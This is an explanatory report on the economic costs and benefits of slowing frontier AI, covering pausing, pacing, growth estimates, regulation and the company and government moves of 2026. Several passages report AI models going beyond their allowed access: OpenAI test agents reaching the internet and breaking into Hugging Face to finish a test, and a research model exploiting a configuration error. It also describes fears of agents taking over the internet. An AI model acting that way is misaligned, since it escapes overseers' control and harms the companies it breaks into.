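# The economic costs of slowing AI: delayed gains, market disruption and the record of over-regulation

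## What slowing AI means and how its cost is counted

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have argued about whether to slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People who favour slowing down want time to make those systems safe. People who oppose it argue that it would delay cures and productivity gains, cause investments to lose their value, and create rules that may stay in force long after anyone needs them. The dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about the economic question of how much a society loses when a technology arrives late, and who bears the loss.

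A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. Companies create a model through training, a very large computation done in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users each time they make a request. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and households, and its speed depends on more than access. A hospital can buy access to a model in an afternoon and still need years to reorganise its work around it.

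A rule that halts training delays the next model, but people can keep using existing models, and the rule does little to slow their spread. The cost of the halt is therefore the value the next model would have added beyond what existing models provide as they continue to spread. Treating the total value of AI as the cost of a pause overstates that cost.

### Four kinds of slowdown

A slowdown policy is any rule, agreement or company decision that makes frontier models improve more slowly than they otherwise would. The strictest version is a full pause, which stops frontier training for a period. A longer pause costs more, and opponents doubt that any pause would end on schedule.

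Pacing lets frontier models keep improving, but no faster than safety work allows. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing means that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them do what people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. The cost of pacing depends on which definition is used. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, there is no cost for models below the specified level, and the total depends almost entirely on where that level is set. Under Amodei's, the cost depends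 on how quickly safety work goes, which nobody knows in advance.

Under pre-release approval, a developer may train any model it likes but may not release it until a regulator or independent tester has approved it, much as a drug maker must wait for a licence. The developer pays for training before the review, so the wait delays revenue after the money has been spent.

Limits on use, such as a ban on AI diagnosis without a doctor's signature, restrict what people may do with a model that already exists. They slow diffusion first, and slow the frontier only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for the next training run. But they can take away gains that people already have, as happened briefly when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

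### From the 2023 letter to the delays of 2026

The first proposal to draw wide attention was a full pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. Amodei argues that the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study in the extra months. A delay has economic benefits as well as costs, and the benefits depend on what people do with the time.

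Opinion inside the companies shifted in July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that, during a test, OpenAI models got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for material that would help complete the test. By the end of that month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the immediate objections: regulatory capture (firms bending regulation to suit themselves), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

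The companies then did stop some of this work for short periods. On 18 August OpenAI announced a halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the halt to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The halt lasted two weeks, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and the largest planned run stayed on hold after other work had restarted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said the halt would affect later releases. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the inference it covers.

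OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Around the same time, the company in effect applied pre-release approval to itself when it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

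Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also sketched a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors, and pacing itself. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that no incident prompted the delay, that current products were unaffected, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

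StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls the delay a pause. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and presents the delay as pacing. The label matters less than the scope of the delay, which applied to the start of one training run at one company.

All these stops were short, partial and voluntary, so they provide little evidence of what a binding slowdown across the industry would cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the frontier needs predictable and verifiable pacing. The US government has shown little interest in imposing such pacing. President Trump gathered AI company leaders at the White House on 29 September, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press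 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### Three costs that people run together

Economists usually think of the cost of slowing AI as gains that arrive later. If a new model would have helped chemists find a drug in 2028, and a slowdown delays the discovery to 2029, patients go another year without the drug. Such delays hurt nearly everyone a little and a few people a great deal. Advocates of pacing do not deny this, including Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

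The loss from a delay depends on whether the technology has a level effect, which raises output by a fixed share, or a growth effect, which changes how fast output rises every year. If a technology lifts output once by 2 per cent, a one-year delay costs the economy 2 per cent of one year's output, after which it catches up. If the technology instead raises annual growth from 2 per cent to 4, the economy grows just as fast after a one-year delay as it would have done, but from a lower base. For as long as the faster growth lasts, output stays about 2 per cent below where it would have been without the delay, so the total loss is far larger.

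Much of this loss would never appear in national income figures, because they record what people pay and omit consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant but would pay up to $50 gets a surplus of $30 a month. If a better model made the assistant worth $70 to the same person at the same price, the surplus would rise to $50. Delaying that model by six months would therefore cost the user $20 a month, or $120 in all, without changing what they spend. The user would keep the original $30 a month during the delay because the old model would still be available, but a ban on the assistant would eliminate that too.

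Disruption to investment and markets is a different kind of cost. It falls first on shareholders, including pension savers, and on lenders. It then reaches the builders and suppliers that depend on the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which is their spending on buildings, chips and power supply. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, that build and rent out very large data centres. AI-related shares fell in September 2026, but a fall in share prices doesn't destroy data centres, and prices can recover. A shareholder who sells at the bottom loses what the buyer may later gain. Nobody recovers the physical and human losses, such as a half-built site that never opens, chips that age in storage, or a supplier that goes bankrupt and lays off its staff.

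A company's private loss can also be much larger than society's. When OpenAI announced its August halt, its investors were already unhappy. By 刘's figures, its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. If a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI loses a sale but society loses almost nothing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses for those weeks mainly risks its place in the race, which it keeps if its rivals pause too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from this bind, in which each laboratory might accept a slower pace for all but not want to slow down alone.

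A rule may also stay in force after the danger it addressed has passed, or after better safeguards have made it unnecessary. The cost then falls on firms that never start and on the customers who would have bought from them. Established firms may even profit, since they can afford to comply, which is one reason it matters who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Repealing an outdated rule prevents further losses but doesn't recover earlier ones. Because such a rule has no set end date, its cost has no obvious limit, and a delay that was expected to be short and inexpensive can last longer and cost more.

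### False alarms and missed harms

Anyone who decides whether to restrict a model can raise a false alarm, by restricting one that was safe enough, or miss a harm, by permitting one that was not.

| | The model was safe enough | The model was not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | False alarm: people lose the gains, or get them late | Harm avoided |
| **Permitted** | People get the gains on time | Missed harm: people suffer the damage |

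A missed harm usually has victims, a date and an official who signed the approval, while a false alarm has none of these. A patient who dies because of a false alarm never learns that, and neither does a founder whose product never became possible. The restriction also prevents anyone from gathering evidence against it, because a model that never runs cannot be shown to be safe. A catastrophe averted by a justified restriction leaves no trace either, so the two cells in the top row look alike from outside. Nobody can say whether the training that OpenAI halted in August would have done any damage, and 刘 reports that some online commenters suspected "safety" might become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

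The table therefore supports neither caution nor speed by default. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is and how likely. If a false alarm costs $1 billion in lost gains, a missed harm does $99 billion of damage, and a restriction would prevent all of that damage, then restricting is the better bet whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 per cent. If the lost gains are $33 billion instead, the chance must exceed 25 per cent. Two people who agree about the danger can thus disagree about the policy because they estimate the cost of waiting differently.

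People who think the costs are too high argue that the gains from AI are so large, and temporary limits so likely to stay in place, that governments should not slow frontier development without much stronger evidence of danger. Those who think the costs are justified reply that most of the gains will still come, a little later, while some of the possible losses would be irreversible. Economists who model the trade-off find that the right speed depends on how large the risk is, how much of it waiting removes, and how much people value having the gains soon.

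## The case that delay costs too much

The case against slowing AI rests on several premises. Growth compounds, so even a small reduction becomes a large loss over time. Part of that loss is in health and lives, though nobody can identify the victims. AI may eventually produce most growth, which would make the loss enormous. Regulators have reasons to restrict more than they should, and a country that holds back its own companies gives its rivals an advantage. People can accept some of these premises and reject others, and some support the case more strongly than others.

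### Small changes in growth are worth a great deal

*A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (Clancy 2026) estimates what the United States would gain from one year of slightly faster growth. Clancy is an economist at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. American output per person is about $90,000 and normally grows by about 2 per cent a year. If it grew by 2.1 per cent for one year and then returned to 2 per cent, the extra growth would add $90 per person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million Americans. That gain would recur every year because later growth would start from a slightly higher base. The average American is about 40 and has 25 working years left, so the total over that period would be $765 billion.

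Health gains add to this. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years each year. If medical progress causes most of that rise, and also runs 5 per cent faster for the year, each person gains an extra 0.005 years of life, or 1.8 days. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the US Department of Health and Human Services' range, so the extra days are worth $479 billion in total. Income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion. A fuller model, which discounts later gains and counts people not yet born, gives the same figure. At the top of the department's range, $1.5 million, the health gain alone would be about $2.6 trillion.

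Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has drawn on the essay to argue against slowing AI. If the essay's calculation is reversed, a slowdown that took a tenth of a percentage point off American growth for one year would cost $1.2 trillion.

That estimate assumes the economy never makes up the lost output. It may do so, because a company that halts training for six months might later catch up by training a better model with newer chips and methods. If output returned to its old path after two years, the income loss would be about $61 billion instead of $765 billion. Clancy also assumes that people share the gains broadly, and does not estimate how much any AI policy would change growth. The calculation implies that a slowdown would need a benefit worth hundreds of billions of dollars to justify even a slight permanent loss of output, but whether a particular slowdown would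 cause such a loss is an empirical question.

### The invisible graveyard

Clancy's $479 billion represents about 1.7 million years of life. The loss would be concentrated in some families rather than spread so thinly that none would notice. A new treatment gives some patients decades of life and does nothing for everyone else, so if it is delayed, some people die who would have lived. Critics of slow drug approval call these deaths the invisible graveyard.

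If a cure for cancer could arrive in 5 years but arrives in 15, everyone it would have saved in those ten years dies because of the delay. Doctors will record cancer as the cause of death, and relatives cannot blame a decision about AI training because nobody knows which discovery the model that was never trained would have made.

Slower growth also keeps people poor for longer, and dollar totals understate that harm. An extra $90 a year is a thousandth of the average American's share of output, but a tenth of the income of someone living on $900 a year. An estimate for the United States leaves out most of the people who need growth most, although advanced AI might also take longest to reach them.

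Few people on either side would say that a death matters less because nobody can trace its cause. They disagree about whether new frontier models would speed up medical research and whether patients would get the results sooner. If clinical trials take up most of the time between a discovery and a treatment, a model that arrives six months earlier may bring the treatment forward by much less. Even if delay does kill people, that doesn't settle whether to slow down, because going too fast could also have victims who can't be identified in advance.

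### AI as the source of most growth

Clancy's calculations concern progress in general, to which AI is one contributor among many. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses campaigners who favour technology and growth but make an exception for AI. It goes further than Clancy, arguing that in simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth rates at least tenfold. The number of workers normally limits growth, because a firm can buy more machines but still needs people to run them. If software and robots can do that work too, the firm can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output to reinvest. AI would then drive nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, so stopping it would be much like stopping technology itself.

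The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

The comparison to banning electricity in 1880 fits some slowdowns better than others. The first public power stations were a year or two away, so a ban would have kept electricity out of almost every home and factory. A halt to frontier training is closer to freezing the design of generators while electricians go on wiring buildings, because people could keep adopting existing AI models. The cost of the halt would depend on how good those models already were.

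A reader made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise to "something comfortably above 5%/year" because people would keep adapting AI to robotics and other uses. The reader also doubted that any proposed pause would stop progress completely.

The essay's author was "very skeptical" and asked for reasons. The reader replied that current systems already had enough general intelligence to take over a fair amount of manual labour. The reader thought the rest was fairly ordinary engineering: deciding which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs, and perhaps making chips more energy-efficient. The reader expected robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause by 2027.

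The author did not expect that to happen with or without a pause, but added that the answer also depends on what a pause restricts. As the author understood them, most proposals would limit the supply of the specialised chips that AI companies use. That would slow robotics too, because training robots takes a lot of computation, as does simulating some of the training data. It would slow robotics less than language models, because robotics is limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power.

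Neither of them offered data, so the exchange does not settle how fast growth would be under a pause. But the author's doubts about robots weaken the case against a short pause. If robots will not do a tenth of today's manual work by 2030 anyway, a pause of a year or two would sacrifice little of that automation before then. The large loss would come later, if a boom began a year or two late. The forecast that AI will drive most growth is a strong reason to oppose a long or open-ended pause, but a much weaker reason to oppose a six-week delay to one training run.

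### Why regulators might restrict too much

Opponents of slowing AI also doubt that governments can judge when a restriction does more good than harm, because failing to prevent a harm can end an official's career, while restricting something harmless usually goes unnoticed.

In the earlier example of a $33 billion false alarm and a $99 billion missed harm, restriction made sense above a 25 per cent chance of harm. Even a sensible, honest official who is sensitive to blame might feel only a tenth of the cost of the false alarm, and would then restrict the model above about 3 per cent. Models with a risk between 3 and 25 per cent would stay off the market, although society would do better to permit them.

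Advocates of faster progress usually support this argument with history. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* describes nuclear power supporters' belief that hostility to the industry led to millions of avoidable deaths from coal pollution. In early October 2026, US Vice President JD Vance compared the excitement around AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to Covid-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

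Whether regulators lean towards restriction is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between agencies. Some may lean towards permission, especially where the companies they oversee are rich and have political allies. If officials do lean towards restriction, that is a reason to give rules an expiry date or make regulators publish the estimated cost of each delay, and a reason to have no rules only if such remedies fail. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did in November, because the company itself loses revenue if the alarm is false.

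### What rivals would gain

The Trump administration has relied mainly on a different argument, that a slower America would lose to China. In mid-September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September but said that guardrails could be added (Ingham 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

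The next day Trump went further, writing on social media that AI needs no control except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. On the same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also criticised the calls to slow down and warned that fear-mongering would disrupt the global governance of AI. Guo's criticism undercuts Trump's suggestion that China welcomes a slowdown, but it gives no sign that China would slow down too.

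Vice President Vance was more willing to discuss the risks and more suspicious of the companies' motives. He told reporters on 14 September that it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation, and called their appeals "a bit of a Trojan horse" (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)). He still wanted to "regulate smartly", under rules that Congress and the White House both support, while staying ahead of China.

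On the All-In podcast, Vance said that people who knew Amodei considered him earnest, and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". This time Vance objected to what the companies themselves were doing. *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also said that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool, and that companies desperate for defences against it could not get them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued similarly that Altman and Amodei can control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework, according to Scribner. Other senior Republicans were more open to new rules. *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (Luo, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported guardrails for the industry.

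Much of this has little to do with the cost of delay. Anyone who tells a company to stop building something dangerous accepts that stopping may be right, so the only open question is who should decide. The companies reply that none of them wants to stop alone.

The argument that slowing AI would let China pull ahead is strongest if China does not slow down too. In that case, the United States may lose sales, skilled staff and perhaps military advantage, and the danger from AI built elsewhere remains. But if Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, many medical discoveries still arrive, perhaps somewhat later, and patients can still benefit. If every country slows together, patients wait longer but no rival pulls ahead. An opponent of slowing therefore cannot count both the full loss of cures and the full loss to rivals.

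How much is lost when a customer moves from an American company to a Chinese one also depends on a value judgement. The world as a whole may lose little, but the loss is serious to someone who gives American interests extra weight, or who fears what the Chinese government would do with the most capable AI. For people who hold either view, the argument is a strong reason to prefer an international agreement to a purely national rule. It rules out any slowdown only if no such agreement is possible.

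### How much risk would justify the loss

Even if all the empirical premises are true, opposing a slowdown requires weighing delayed gains against a chance of disaster. Clancy's prices allow a rough comparison. If the average American has about 39 years left to live, 340 million Americans have about 13 billion years of life left between them. At $282,000 a year, those years are worth about $3,700 trillion. Giving up a tenth of a percentage point of growth for one year would lose $1.2 trillion, roughly a three-thousandth of that. It would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

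If AI instead raised annual growth tenfold, from 2 per cent to 20, losing one year of that growth would cost about 180 times as much. A slowdown would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points to be worthwhile. So the economic case against slowing is weak for someone who takes the danger seriously but sees AI as one more useful technology. It is far stronger for someone who expects explosive growth, although AI that powerful might also be more dangerous.

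This comparison counts only people who are alive now, and the answer changes completely if it includes everyone who might ever live. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recalls that two decades ago the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated, on utilitarian grounds, that a delay of "over 10 million years" might be justified if it reduced existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, by a single percentage point. Many opponents of slowing AI reject giving the distant future so much weight. They give priority to people who are alive today or soon will be, and those are the people who would die waiting for a cure.

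Others also count the interests of the AI systems. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Barnett says that ranking human values above those of AI is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral view. Barnett would value satisfying an advanced AI's preferences for their own sake, and considers the benefits at stake "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks".

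*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues for a similar position from history. The spread of farming brought violence and slavery and wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures. For them it was the end of the world, but a larger world continued. The author expects most valuable events in future to happen among digital minds, hopes that humans will live beside them in peace, and would accept the loss of the familiar world in exchange for prosperity. Growth forecasts can't settle whether that is a good trade, because someone who cares above all about human survival would see a future without humans as the catastrophe to avoid.

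## The case that a slower pace is worth its price

Most people who would accept a slower pace agree that the gains from AI are large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he still wants to slow it down. Supporters of a slower pace argue that the loss from delaying these gains is small compared with the harm that slowing down might prevent, and that a well-designed policy would let people keep most of the benefits AI already provides.

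### Growth of 9 per cent instead of 10

In an August 2025 podcast interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei about the risk of delay. If AI could make the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, wasn't the big risk that clumsy regulation would slow it down and people would miss out? Amodei answered that the choice was more like 10 per cent growth or 9 per cent with "insurance against all of these risks". He worried more that AI would overheat than that it would stall, because it could move so quickly.

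The cost of that insurance builds up over time. An economy growing at 10 per cent a year is 2.6 times its original size after ten years. At 9 per cent it is 2.4 times, or about 9 per cent smaller, and takes roughly 13 months longer to reach the larger size. At the usual 2 per cent it would be only 1.2 times its original size, so a society that paid for the insurance throughout the decade would still be far richer than one without advanced AI. The argument is strongest for people who expect an enormous boom, because if AI added only one percentage point to growth, the same insurance would cost the entire gain.

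Amodei offered 9 per cent as an illustration and did not derive it from a model. The comparison with insurance is also loose, because insurance compensates for a loss after it happens, whereas a slower pace is meant to prevent one. Its value depends on how much danger it removes, which nobody has measured.

A reader of the interview thought that even Amodei gave growth too much weight, and cited a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI. Christiano argued that material progress must end long before human society does. The essay uses economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its current rate for 1 per cent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10 to the power of 140 times as much as all of modern society. Since that is absurd, growth must eventually level off. Faster growth today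 only makes that happen sooner, whereas extinction would prevent humanity from ever reaching that level. Another reader replied that few people care about the distant future as much as about the next 30 years.

### How Amodei came round to slowing down

In the same interview, Amodei said that pausing AI was "just not possible" because foreign adversaries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars at stake already opposed much milder measures. The reader who cited Christiano pointed out that Anthropic itself had written in March 2023 that halting AI progress might become necessary.

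Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies agreed to slow down or governments made them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. By June, Amodei wanted binding rules for the most powerful models, as he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Independent testers would check the models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed.

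In September Amodei called for slowing the pace of AI improvement because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On this view, an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to make models safer.

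Damage of that size would not by itself justify much of a slowdown. By Clancy's figures, even a slight, lasting setback to American progress would cost more, at $1.2 trillion. The case for slowing down depends on Amodei's further claim that the possible damage would keep rising as models became more powerful.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down, but he still rejects a pause. He now believes that democracies can coordinate without losing their lead, and he wants governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible. The obstacle from January remains because that agreement does not yet exist.

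### What pacing would leave alone

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed the most detailed plan for limiting new abilities while people keep using existing models. It offered the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until something better is ready.

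A longer-lasting option would require each frontier company to devote at least 70 per cent of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

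Instead of setting quotas, the government could bar companies from using an AI model in their own research until, say, nine months after it finished training. The most ambitious option would limit risk directly, for example to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk. The group thinks this would work best if competent people ran it, but admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

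Under the quotas, a hospital could keep using the AI it has and might pay less for it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. This would give existing models well over twice the capacity, which should lower prices or ease limits on use. The hospital would still have to wait for better models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year.

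Most of the plan's cost would come from that delay, so it matters when pacing starts. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing would be worthwhile from roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point run from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict pacing would be worthwhile now.

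### Rules made after an accident

Even someone who cares only about growth might prefer early restraint if the alternative is a crackdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing sooner or later, as incidents continue and the speed of progress starts to frighten people. Leicht warns that policymakers will "reach for a flawed version" unless someone works out the details beforehand.

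Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that leads to rules costing $1 trillion in lost output. If slowing down halves that chance, it saves $100 billion on average, not counting the damage from the accident itself. Slowing down would be good for growth if it cost less than this.

The export controls that led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a small example of a hurried rule. According to Techdirt, the US government imposed them after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The quotas, by contrast, would leave existing models in use. The ban was short, so it is better evidence that hurried rules are blunt than that they last. Nuclear power provides a longer record of how governments respond to accidents.

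Lack of preparation can also make a slowdown more expensive. The AI Futures Project warns that if countries agreed to a sudden international pause without a way to check what each other's data centres were doing, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips. With the right monitoring, those chips could keep running for customers.

Early rules can also be bad. Amodei says Anthropic did not push for binding laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. The backlash argument therefore supports early restraint only if the restraint makes an accident less likely or gives governments a better tool for responding to one.

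### Fewer rules for medicine, more for AI

Some people who want to restrict frontier AI would loosen the rules on almost everything else. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two widely read bloggers, have long criticized slow drug approval, but both supported SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Amodei has set out a similar position in detail.

When regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than AI itself, Amodei worries more that they will hold up progress than that they will miss a danger. A drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European approval, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than the agencies can handle. He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups that would let trials recruit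 fewer patients.

AI may need different treatment because its worst failures might be worldwide and irreversible. If a city allows too much building, the harm is local and later councils can change the rules. A regulator can withdraw a dangerous drug, though too late for some patients. But it may be impossible to recall an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself around the world. Light regulation is usually safe enough because people can learn from mistakes and correct them, but they may not survive a mistake of this kind. Even strong evidence that housing and drug rules are excessive is therefore a poor guide to handling this risk.

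This reasoning applies only to models that could do that kind of damage. In June Amodei still compared frontier models to aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people without threatening humanity, and said that stricter measures might become necessary later. Critiques such as *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* deny that AI deserves a category of its own at all.

Faster drug approval could more than make up for a modest delay in AI. If reform cut a year from the approval process, patients would get a new drug sooner even if the AI model that helped design it arrived six months late. An opponent of slowing AI can reply that society could adopt the reform without the delay, and patients would then gain the full year.

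### Who profits from a slower race

The companies asking for a slower pace might profit from it. According to 虎嗅网's *发展AI，要有重大变化？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Anthropic had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion in July but had also agreed to rent about $80 billion of computing power from two suppliers. On this account, if every leading company slowed down, Anthropic could spend less on computing ahead of its planned share sale without falling behind. Albergotti (2026) draws the same conclusion in the title of *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*.

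Other critics worry about barriers to entry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said that "a handful of entities" must not control AI (Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*). He did not accuse the laboratories of acting in bad faith. In a podcast interview, he compared misbehaving agents to a bug that makes a database lose data, where the developer has to stop and fix the problem (林, 2026, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*). Microsoft also has a commercial interest here, since it develops its own models and advises customers not to depend on a single supplier.

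The investor Bill Gurley objected to special treatment for AI and argued that ordinary product liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes, could cover it. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, feared that people would use incidents of AI escaping control to justify concentrating power. David Sacks told the labs to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

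A cartel normally makes money by selling less at a higher price. The AI Futures Project's quotas would instead tend to increase supply, because companies would have to offer more of their computing power to customers. But the quotas could still protect established companies. A newcomer with few customers could hardly devote 70 per cent of its capacity to serving them, so a fair version would have to exempt companies until they reached the frontier.

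The leading AI companies also have something to lose from a slowdown. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that the technology analyst Dan Ives expects Meta and others to use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. A policy that profits a company can still be good for everyone else. The company's motives are a reason to have independent people write and enforce the rules, which is Karpf's main demand.

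Product liability is a serious alternative to slowing AI for ordinary harms, and the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to order payment. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to avoid the harms that a slower pace is meant to prevent.

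### Slowing down alone

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted in September that anything had really slowed. The laboratories had not announced a moratorium on training, and Luria thought either everyone would race or everyone would agree to slow down. The employees who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), largely agree, which is why they asked for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together.

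Willingness to cooperate seemed to grow that month, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But a laboratory can endorse a slower pace without slowing down, and none of the four could see whether the others were following through. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and have independent auditors check the reports. Each company could then prove to its rivals that it had slowed down.

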